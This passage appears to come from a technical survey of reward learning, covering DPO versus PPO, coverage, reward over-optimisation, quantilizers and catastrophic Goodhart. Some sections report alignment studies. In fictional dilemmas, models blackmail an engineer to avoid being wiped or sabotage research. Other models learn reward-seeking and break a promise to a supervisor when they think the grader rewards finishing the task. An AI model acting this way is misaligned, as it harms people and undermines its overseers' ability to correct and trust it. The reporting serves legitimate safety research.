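| Stays close | 71.6% | 26.4% | 2% | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| Drifts | 7.3% | 2.7% | 90% | 0.58 | 3.2 |

The DPO loss does not depend on C, so it is the same for both policies. Under RLHF, the policy that drifts would receive a penalty of 3.2, far more than the reward difference of 1 between A and B.

But RLHF's reward model has no data on C either. If it scores A at 1 and both B and C at 0, the best policy gives C about 1% of the time. If it mistakenly scores C at 3, the best policy gives C 18% of the time, and at a score of 6.7 it gives C 90% of the time, matching the second policy in the table. So RLHF can go as wrong as DPO, as we would expect from Swamy and colleagues' equivalence theorem, but only if the reward model makes a very large error about C.

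*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) uses a more extreme version in which the reference policy never gives C and A wins every comparison. Any policy that never gives B minimises the DPO loss, including one that gives C 90% of the time. RLHF always gives A, because its best policy multiplies the reference policy's probabilities and C's is zero. Xu and colleagues conclude that every policy RLHF can produce also minimises the DPO loss, but that RLHF can't produce some of the policies that do. The second conclusion depends on C having zero probability under the reference policy. A language model gives every string of words some probability, so in practice the KL penalty strongly discourages nonsense but doesn't rule it out.

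### How much coverage each method needs

*Coverage* describes how well the training data represent the answers a policy may give. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the compared answers came from the reference policy and measures coverage by the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). *Global coverage* means that this ratio stays below some constant C for every possible policy π. *Local coverage* requires this only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference.

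Global coverage is a demanding condition. In the example, the policy that always gives the nonsense answer has a ratio of 1/0.02, so C must be at least 50. If a real language model gives each word of a 100-word answer a probability of one half, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, and C must be at least 10³⁰.

Suppose a learned reward, explicit or implicit, has an average squared error of ε on the reference policy's answers. Song and colleagues prove that DPO's policy then falls short of the best one by at most order C√ε, where C is the global constant. The bound for RLHF replaces C with the local constant, which is never larger and may be much smaller.

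RLHF needs only local coverage because its policy can't stray far. The policy must do at least as well as the reference on the learned reward minus the penalty. If the reward model's scores all lie between −R and R, the policy can gain at most 2R in score, so it can't afford a penalty above 2R:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R/β

With R = 1 and β = 1, the limit is 2, which rules out the policy that drifts. The argument works only if the scores are limited. Developers usually limit them by clipping or normalising, but DPO's implicit reward has no comparable limit.

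Without global coverage, DPO has no guarantee. Suppose again that the reference never gives C, and that DPO's implicit rewards for A and B are both too low by just 0.1. At β = 1, the policy then gives each about 9.5% less often than it should, and the missing probability goes to C. The KL divergence is infinite, and so is the loss. A real reference policy gives every answer some probability, so the loss would be finite. Local coverage isn't complete protection either, because a policy can have a modest KL divergence from the reference and still make a very rare answer many times more likely.

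Song and colleagues turned the analysis into a method, *hybrid preference optimization* (HyPO), which adds a KL penalty on the policy's own answers to the DPO loss. HyPO needs new answers sampled from the policy, but it doesn't need labels for them or a reward model. On summaries of Reddit posts, with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, HyPO achieved a win rate of 50.5%, compared with 44.4% for DPO, and reduced divergence from the reference policy from 69 to 49. It still did worse than PPO, which Song and colleagues suggest may be because a separately learned reward generalises better.

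A policy can improve by moving probability to answers that nobody compared. If people prefer answers that cite one source to answers that cite none, a policy that has learned to favor more sources will start to cite two or three. Song and colleagues simulated 100 answers with 16 features each, and their 10,000 comparisons covered only 50 of the answers, not including the best one. Both DPO and reinforcement learning made the best answer more likely, even though the answers that had won comparisons became less likely on average. But when the answers had no features in common, DPO raised the average probability of the unseen answers without any information about their quality. A fall in the probability of winning answers, which Tang and colleagues also observed, can therefore mean either that the policy has found better answers or that it has moved toward answers without evidence that they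 are better.

### DPO against PPO in 2024

Xu and colleagues tested whether drift matters for real language models. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on Alpaca, a general set of instructions. They then trained it on SafeRLHF, a dataset that compares answers on safety and helpfulness. Coverage was poor because the SafeRLHF answers differed in style from what the fine-tuned model would write. Separate evaluation models scored the results. The table gives helpfulness relative to a model released by the makers of SafeRLHF.

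| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO, after fine-tuning on safe answers from SafeRLHF | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| DPO, four rounds on the policy's own answers | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| PPO, after fine-tuning on safe answers from SafeRLHF | 99.6% | +4.47 |

Fine-tuning the reference model on safe answers from the same data brought it closer to the comparison data, and DPO's safety improved by 16 points. PPO hardly needed this fine-tuning to be safe. DPO caught up with PPO on safety when the policy wrote new answers in each round, but a reward model labelled those answers, so this was a two-stage method too. This version of DPO was also still much less helpful than PPO.

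On the HH-RLHF dialogues, the gap was smaller, with GPT-4 preferring PPO's answers 42% of the time, DPO's 30%, and the rest ties. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% of the test problems after fine-tuning on correct programs and 22.4% after PPO. After DPO it solved none, and much of its output was meaningless code. PPO used the data set's test cases as its reward, so it had an exact grade for every program the model wrote during training, while DPO used only a fixed collection of right and wrong programs. DPO's collapse looks like drift, but PPO's lead here is weak evidence about how it would do with a learned reward model.

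PPO also needed careful tuning. On the easiest problems in APPS, another programming benchmark, a basic version of PPO reduced the 34-billion-parameter model's success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%. Larger batches, normalised estimates of how good each action was, and a slowly updated reference policy raised it to 44.4%. Comparing DPO with the basic version would have made DPO look better, which may explain some of the earlier results in its favour.

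### New kinds of prompt

In these experiments the answers were unfamiliar, but the test prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta et al., 2023) tested policies on unfamiliar prompts as well. It compared three policies built on LLaMA-7B. The first was trained only on demonstrations, by *supervised fine-tuning*, which is behavioural cloning for language models. The second was fine-tuned in the same way and then trained with RLHF. The third used best-of-N sampling, in which a reward model chose among 16 answers from the fine-tuned policy.

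For summarisation, the models were trained on Reddit posts and tested on news articles, with GPT-4 judging each summary against a reference summary. Best-of-16 did best on both and supervised fine-tuning did worst. All three methods did worse on news, by similar amounts. The reward model's ranking accuracy fell only from 75.8% to 71.6%, and people also agree with each other less about the news summaries, so it may not have become any worse at judging. In that case, the weak point was the policy that wrote the summaries, since the reward model could choose well among 16 candidates but couldn't improve them.

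For instruction following, the models came from AlpacaFarm, a system for studying how models learn from feedback, and were tested on two new sets of prompts. On AlpacaEval, a varied collection of user requests, the three policies again lost similar amounts of performance. The other set contained requests whose steps build on each other, such as drafting a text and then reworking it. On this set, RLHF lost much less performance than supervised fine-tuning. RLHF performed better in absolute terms on every test, but its loss was clearly smaller than fine-tuning's only under the largest shift.

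This comparison doesn't separate the effect of direct versus two-stage learning from the effect of different training data. The fine-tuned policy learned only from demonstrations, while the other two also used human comparisons. Kirk and colleagues didn't train a DPO policy on those comparisons.

RLHF made the answers less varied. Kirk and colleagues had each policy write 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The RLHF policy's summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning, and its summaries of different posts were slightly more alike. Best-of-16 also uses a reward model but didn't reduce variety across posts, so using a reward model isn't enough to cause that loss.

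The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty predicts some loss of variety. Kirk and colleagues set β to 0.05, so if one summary scores 0.1 higher than another, the formula multiplies its odds against the other by e² ≈ 7.4. A stronger penalty, meaning a larger β, should restore variety. But when they raised β, both quality and the variety of summaries for a given post fell, so something in the training process besides its objective must also be responsible.

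### New rules

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, studied a sharper shift, in which the correct decisions change and the prompt explains how. In one task, a card game, the model saw four cards and had to combine their values, using each card once, to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model followed directions through city streets. It had to answer with compass points, such as "northeast", during training, and with "left", "slightly right" and so on in the test. Each task had a version in words and a version with images.

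Chu and colleagues first used supervised fine-tuning to teach Llama-3.2-Vision-11B to answer in the right format. They then continued with either more supervised fine-tuning or PPO, which used rewards from a program that checked the answers. The table gives success rates under the new rules (for navigation, the share of correct steps).

| Task | Starting model | More fine-tuning | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
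| Cards, in words | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, in words | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

More demonstrations made the model worse at all four. An accuracy of 1.3% is well below what guessing among a few directions would achieve, so the fine-tuned model was probably still answering with compass points when the prompt called for "left" or "right". Every demonstration had used compass points, so the model could imitate the demonstrations without reading that part of the prompt.

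The PPO policy never learned a reward function, because a program supplied the rewards in training, and it had no access to one in the test. It is an example of a policy that copes with new rules without containing a model of what makes its decisions good. But its training depended on a correct reward function, which is easy to write for a card game but very hard for most chatbot requests. PPO's gains were also modest compared with the damage from fine-tuning, and PPO did not work without the initial fine-tuning.

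Fine-tuning can do better with different data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) filters the demonstrations, instead of changing the training method, to try to close the gap between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in models that handle images. It also cites evidence that fine-tuning fairly small models on a stronger model's answers can improve their reasoning more than reinforcement learning does.

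There is less theory about such shifts. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gap between an RLHF policy's performance on its training data and on new data shrinks as 1/√n, if the reward is linear and the data cover its features. But the result assumes that the new data come from the training distribution, so it doesn't apply when the jack's value changes.

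### Examples of good behaviour, or reasons for it

Developers can combine training methods. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's recipe for training recent Claude models and the experiments that led to it. Claude first learns from documents about its *constitution*, a statement of how it should act and why, then from demonstrations of good answers to difficult questions, and finally from reinforcement learning in varied environments.

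The experiments use fictional dilemmas to test whether a model will do something harmful to reach its goal. In one, company emails show that an engineer is about to wipe the model and is having an affair, so the model could blackmail him. In others, the model could sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22% of the time on average. Its safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chat, without the tools and independence that the dilemmas involve.

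Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaves well. They then varied what the training answers contained:

| Training data | Size (tokens) | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
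| The same, with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The AI always makes the right decision in the training data for the second and third rows, so something else must explain the improvement from 15% to 3%. Kutasov and colleagues credit the explanations, which discuss the AI's values and obligations instead of just ignoring the chance to do harm.

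The last row is more surprising because the training cases hardly resemble the test. In them, a user asks for advice about an ethical problem, and the AI only has to give a thoughtful answer. Training on these cases worked as well on the test as training on the largest set of dilemmas resembling the test, with about 1/28 of the data. It also worked better on a separate automated audit that covers many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on the dilemmas resembling the test improved the test score but not the audit result, so a developer who looked only at the test would have thought the two models equally safe.

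The quality of the advice was crucial. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting step, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19%. Rewriting may have improved the answers in several ways, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons.

In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories were written to address blackmail. In tests on a smaller model, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding tools to the reinforcement learning environments also helped a little, even though the model did not need them.

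A model that learns written principles as well as examples is similar to a clerk who knows what the shop stands to lose as well as which refunds to grant. Both have information that applies to cases the examples don't cover. Written principles still aren't a utility function, because a constitution doesn't score outcomes and the model has to judge how to weigh one consideration against another.

The same study includes a case where a learned utility function did badly. Kutasov and colleagues used the preference model from Claude's RLHF training to select the best answers to the similar dilemmas. The resulting policy improved even less than the one in the second row of the table. They think the preference model, which like Claude had learned mostly from chat, was a poor judge of how an AI should act in these situations.

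Kutasov and colleagues ran most of these experiments on two older models, and they don't claim that their tests would detect every kind of misbehaviour. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote on behalf of another Anthropic team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. That fits the results for training on similar dilemmas better than the results for training on advice and documents, which generalized further. But even those methods could fall short in situations Kutasov and colleagues didn't test.

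### Learning what the grader wants

Policies trained with reinforcement learning generalised well to unfamiliar inputs in Chu and colleagues' tasks, where the grader was always right. On most tasks the grader is imperfect, and a policy may learn to do whatever it thinks the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, a reward-seeking policy acts exactly like one that has learned what the developers intended.

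To separate the two, they changed what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the model on invented articles and textbooks. For one copy, these texts implied that the grader rewards a certain feature f, such as a particular way of writing loops in code, while the developers prefer the opposite. For the other copy, the texts implied the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

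grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the developers prefer f)

If the first copy uses the feature 80% of the time and the second 30% of the time, the gap is 50 points. A model that follows its developers' preferences has a negative gap, and one that ignores both has a gap of zero. Testing a single belief wouldn't be enough, because a model that has read that graders like a certain kind of loop might use it on the assumption that users like it too.

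Højmark and colleagues applied the measure to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over the run. When they set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers, the gap stayed small and changed less, so the model hadn't simply become more obedient to everyone.

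The method was tested on models whose tendencies were already known. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on its rewards had a gap of 86 points on one coding feature, compared with 33 for the original model. When models were trained to please the user, the grader or the developers, the gap in favour of the intended party was in each case largest on short programming tasks.

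The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, a model has to promise its supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. Whether the late version of o3 kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. The early version's behaviour depended on this much less. So a developer who tests the late version while it believes honesty is rewarded could see it keep its promises, and get no warning of what it would do if it believed finishing the task was rewarded instead.

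## What happens when a reward function learned on one distribution is optimised?

A reward model learns from the answers or actions in its training data. Once developers train a policy to score well on it, the policy starts to produce different answers, and training favours the ones that score highest. So optimisation changes the cases that the reward model has to score, even if the prompts and the environment stay the same. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this distribution shift a central concern in RLHF. Selecting for high scores also selects for overrated answers, so even a reward model that overrates and underrates ordinary answers equally often will overrate many of the answers it ranks highest.

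### A small average error can allow a large regret

Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2025) asked when an accurate reward model guarantees a good policy. Let D be the distribution of situations and actions (s, a) in the training data, R the true reward and R̂ the learned one. They require the average error to be at most ε:

E over D of |R̂(s, a) − R(s, a)| / range(R) ≤ ε

Here range(R) is the gap between the highest and lowest true rewards. Regret runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. For a given ε and a regret limit L, D is *safe* if every reward model that meets the error requirement leads to a policy with regret below L.

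In a small example of what can go wrong, there is one situation with three actions, and the reward model is wrong only about the rarest action.

| Action | Share of training data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1 | 1 |
| B | 39.9% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1% | 0 | 2 |

The average error is only 0.001 × 2 = 0.002, but the best policy for the learned reward always chooses C, so its regret is 1. The earlier regret bound for a single situation depends on the error at the chosen action, which can be large even when the average error is small. The mistake could easily go unnoticed, because a sample of 1,000 training cases has a 37% chance of containing no example of C.

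Greater accuracy would eventually solve the problem. If D gives every action in every situation some probability, Fluri and colleagues prove that D is safe for a small enough ε. In the example, any ε below 0.001 is enough, because C can't draw level with A unless the reward model overrates it by 1 on 0.1% of the data or makes an even costlier mistake about A. In general, D is safe if

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 · range(J)/range(R) · min D(s, a) · L

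where J is a policy's expected discounted reward. If the agent faces the same situation at every step, this simplifies to ε < 0.7 · min D · L, or 0.0007 · L in the example. The difficulty is min D, the probability of the rarest combination of situation and action. With a million combinations it can't exceed one in a million, and a language model can give far more answers than that. The formula is also nearly as generous as it can be, since nobody could relax it by more than a factor of √2.

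Developers are more likely to fix ε and L in advance. D is then unsafe if some policy has regret of at least L and everything that policy does makes up less than ε of the training data. A reward model could give the maximum reward to everything that policy does and still keep its average error below ε. Fluri and colleagues imagine training a chatbot with a reward model that has learned to penalise harmful answers, but whose training data includes hardly any with a cat emoji in place of every space. If the reward model overrates harmful answers in that style, training could produce a chatbot that gives them.

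Sometimes no training distribution is safe. Suppose ε is 1% and there are 100 harmful policies, each with a style of answer that none of the others uses. Together the styles make up at most 100% of the data, so at least one makes up 1% or less.

Penalising a policy for moving away from the reference policy doesn't remove the problem. With this penalty, a small enough error in the learned reward function guarantees only that the trained policy does better than the reference policy. For a fixed error, Fluri and colleagues prove that RLHF with a KL penalty is unsafe if every prompt has a bad answer that the reference policy gives rarely enough.

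Suppose that in the three-action example the reference policy chooses actions as often as they appear in the data, and β is 1. For the best policy to choose C 90% of the time, the reward model would have to score C at about 9.9, which makes the average error about 0.01. If the reference policy chose C only once in a million times, the score would have to be about 16.8, but the average error would be just 0.000017. The rarer an action is, the higher its score must be to overcome the penalty, but the required score grows only logarithmically, while the action's weight in the average error shrinks in direct proportion to its frequency.

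These worst-case results show that a bad reward model can pass the accuracy test, but not that training is likely to produce one. A network that has learned to penalise harmful answers in a hundred styles may well penalise them in a new one. Fluri and colleagues call their results weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes uses. But McKinney and colleagues did find such errors in their two-room grid.

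For training without a penalty, Fluri and colleagues also derive a set of linear inequalities that D satisfies exactly when it is safe, but calculating these inequalities requires knowing the true reward.

### Leaving out something that matters

A learned utility function can also be wrong more systematically, by omitting something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the system maximises only the first two, which are easier to measure.

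In the example, utility is the sum of the four attributes, and their squares can't add up to more than 100, because users have limited attention and the screen has limited space. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, and diversity and well-being at 7, for a utility of 16. As the system shifts resources to revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement reach 7.07 and diversity and well-being reach zero.

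Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under some conditions, optimising an objective that omits any of the attributes that determine utility eventually drives utility below any given level. Utility must increase with every attribute, and the omitted attributes must be able to fall far enough. The attributes must also compete for resources, so that lowering one makes room to raise another. Finally, the set of feasible states with a utility of at least u must be *compact*, which here means roughly that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either infeasible or bad. If the compactness condition fails, at least one incomplete objective does not have this effect.

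An example with two attributes, x and y, shows how much depends on the assumptions. The system maximises x and ignores y. The attributes share a budget, x + y ≤ 10, and start at x = 2 and y = 8. Each adds 1 to utility per unit above zero and subtracts 3 per unit below zero.

| Assumptions | Result of maximising x | Utility (10 at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| As described, with no lower limit on y | x passes 100 as y passes −90 | −170 and falling |
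| y can't go below −2 | x = 12, y = −2 | 6 |
| y can't go below 0 | x = 10, y = 0 | 10 |
| Each unit is worth 1, even below zero | x grows without limit | 10 throughout |
| Separate limits of 10 on x and y | x = 10, y stays at 8 | 18 |

An unlimited loss therefore requires a shared budget, growing harm from neglecting y, and a y that can fall a long way. A recommendation system could come close to meeting all three conditions. By contrast, the planner lost nothing by ignoring the bridge toll, because no choice of route could change the toll.

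One solution is to hold the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain on the incomplete objective is a real gain. However, it is hard to make a system avoid affecting things that nobody has listed.

Another approach is to keep changing the objective. At the start of the recommendation example, revenue and engagement are the right attributes to maximise, because raising them by one unit takes little away from the other two. The objective becomes harmful only once all four are equal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can steadily increase utility by repeatedly choosing the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resource. This works only if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often people check it. If the system can also hold all other attributes constant, a similar procedure reaches the best feasible state, at least when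 the attributes have diminishing returns.

These people never have to write down the whole utility function. But they must notice what is happening to diversity and well-being, and the system must not stop them from changing its objective.

### Over-optimisation in language models

The rise and fall in the recommendation example also appears in experiments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, wanted to measure how true quality changes as a policy scores higher on a reward model. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its comparisons of pairs of answers, then optimised policies against the smaller models.

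The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the judge's scores rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the judge's score approximately followed

best-of-N sampling: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The first curve peaks at d = a/2b and is back to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues fitted it to data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then confirmed its predictions with up to 60,000.

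Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better final scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely did better than guessing. A KL penalty made the policy stop earlier on the same curve but didn't raise the judge's score at any given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

If a reward model's errors were independent of true quality and both were normally distributed, true quality would rise by a fixed share of every gain in the model's score. Since true quality falls instead, the errors must be systematic or have a different distribution.

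Overoptimisation also occurs when a policy is learned directly from preferences, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven penalty strengths. The win rate, judged by GPT-4, again rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted these curves too. With weak penalties, the policies performed best after only a quarter of the training data.

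The cause may differ between RLHF and DPO. In RLHF, the policy's new answers can expose errors in the reward model, whereas a DPO policy can drift towards answers that nobody compared. Rafailov and colleagues also found that how accurately a DPO policy's implicit reward ranked answers barely predicted the quality of the policy's own answers, so a developer can't use ranking accuracy to decide when to stop training.

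Larger models don't reliably prevent over-optimisation. With direct methods, the 1-billion-parameter model over-optimised almost at once, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimised less. But *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) compares this result with Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size made little difference, and with evidence that more capable agents often score higher on a faulty reward but lower on the true one.

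### How far the data allow a policy to move

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the best divergence depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They prove that the average gain in true reward over the reference policy is at most

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where K is the largest KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of true rewards among possible answers, and p is the share of those answers that suit a given prompt.

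The formula combines two limits. A policy within a divergence of K can't gain more than σ√(2K), however good its information. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so a learner can do no better than find the best of those, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution is about σ√(2 log N) above the average. So the developer should let K grow roughly as log(pM), because a smaller K wastes information and a larger one lets the policy move further than the data can justify.

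By this rule, the limit rises slowly with more data. If p is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter judge, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. Such a close fit is surprising because the theory treats the rewards of different answers as independent, so comparing two answers gives no information about any others, whereas real reward models are useful because they can generalise to answers nobody has compared.

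Developers can also collect new judgments as the policy changes, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's designers keep changing the objective. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeatedly retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) makes small updates to the reward model during training, using information from the policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from a faulty reward function and corrects it by comparing the optimised policy's behaviour with a reference policy's. This focuses the feedback on errors that optimisation has exposed, so people don't have to check the whole function.

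### Choosing among the better ordinary actions

A KL penalty can still let a single rare action become very common. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed *quantilizers*, which limit how much more likely any action can become. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer starts with a base distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks them by estimated utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

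No action can then become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. So for any kind of cost that is never negative,

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution

If people doing a job cause 5 euros of hidden damage a day, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes at most 50 euros a day. This limit holds even if nobody knows what the damage is or includes it in the utility function.

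The next table uses the three-action example again, where the reward model wrongly scores C at 2. The training data serve as both the reference policy and the base distribution.

| Policy | Chance of choosing C | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.1% | 0.80 |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 0.3% | 0.85 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.3 | 4% | 0.91 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 97% | 0.03 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1% | 0.99 |
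| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 10% | 0.90 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.001 | 100% | 0 |

With either method, true reward rises at first and collapses if the developer optimises too hard. But the quantilizer's risk depends only on how common C is, whereas the risk with a KL penalty also depends on how much the reward model overrates C. If C's score were 4 instead of 2, the quantilizers would behave as before, but the policy with β = 0.3 would choose C 97% of the time.

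Best-of-N sampling gives similar protection. It can only return an answer that is among the N draws, so each answer becomes at most N times as likely as under the reference policy. Best-of-10 sampling would return C about 1% of the time.

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) examines when a quantilizer is the right choice. Suppose the utility function omits a penalty of unknown size, and we know only that the demonstrators keep it low on average. Quantilizers then offer the best guarantee of any strategy. If the omitted part could instead be a large bonus but only a limited penalty, pure imitation or pure optimisation has a better guarantee. If it could be an arbitrarily large bonus or penalty, only imitation has any guarantee.

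Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games with faulty rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and the agent trained on that reward leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than full optimisation in all three games. They clearly beat imitation in the hopping game, with q = 0.01, but did somewhat worse in the other two.

Quantilizers also need a good base distribution, and MIRI notes that they behave poorly in repeated games. With q = 0.1 at each of ten steps, a sequence of actions can become up to ten billion times as likely as under the base distribution, so the bound on total harm is useless. Applying q once to whole plans avoids this multiplication, but the system needs a base distribution over ordinary plans.

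### When rare errors are enormous

How well a KL penalty works depends on how common very large errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is true utility and X is the error. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential function, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

If the error X has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a policy that raises the average error by 10 must have a KL divergence of at least 50 from the reference policy. If instead X is heavy-tailed, with a 1/t² chance of exceeding t, the reference policy produces an error above 1,000 once in a million answers. A policy that does so once in a hundred answers raises the average score by at least about 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.08. A policy that produces errors above 100,000 once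 in ten thousand answers raises the average score by at least as much, with a KL divergence of about 0.001.

A policy can therefore score as high as we like with as small a penalty as we like. Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the reference policy, so its true utility need not be higher than the reference's. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

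If X and V are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the best policy's true utility grows without limit as the developer weakens the penalty. But independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues expect it to fail in practice.

Heavy tails also reduce the benefit of quantilizers. Nearly all of the very highest-scoring actions owe their scores to huge errors, so as the top share shrinks, choosing from it eventually gives no more true utility on average than choosing at random from the base distribution. The bound on hidden harm still holds, but taking the risk then brings no benefit.

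Kwa and colleagues examined two real reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies. The models' scores on random text and on a language model's answers mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous result. The researchers also searched for text that the larger model overrates and found little to exploit. A policy that gave the highest-scoring text they found 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of about 13. This suggests that heavy tails aren't the main problem with such models, but rewards from other sources could still have them, as many real-world quantities do.

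A developer can rule out heavy tails by capping the scores. In the three-action example, a cap of 1 would stop C from gaining on A, because A already earns the maximum. The cap would help much less on a prompt where the best answer deserves only 0.2. If the reward model scored a bad answer at 1 on that prompt, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of that answer relative to the best one by about 3,000.

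## What do decisions on one distribution settle about decisions on another?

More data would reduce the reward errors that optimisation exploits. But even watching an expert forever wouldn't reveal the expert's whole utility function, because many functions lead to the same decisions. Some of these functions match the expert's decisions in every environment, but others match only in the environment where the expert acted, so an AI that learned one of those can make bad decisions when the environment changes.

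### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

If every outcome is worth the same, no action can be a mistake, so a constant reward makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell worked out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* which reward functions make a given policy π optimal. When the reward R depends only on the state, the condition is that in every state and for every action a

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

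(I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state to an agent that follows π. Multiplying it by P_π or P_a averages those values over the states that come next under the policy or under action a. So π is optimal if no other action leads to better states on average. Under a constant reward, all states are equally valuable, so every policy meets this condition. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that further observations can't rule out a constant reward, because an expert with no preferences could act in any way, including the way an expert with a goal would.

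Adding a constant to a reward function, or multiplying it by a positive number, only changes the units. *Potential-based shaping*, the source of the misleading bonuses in Fu and colleagues' work, changes the rewards much more. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′, for any function Φ. Over a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

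The terms after −Φ(s₀) cancel in pairs, so the total depends only on where the run starts. The agent can't choose the start, so shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount. The total doesn't depend on the dynamics either, so shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment as long as γ stays the same, as Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999.

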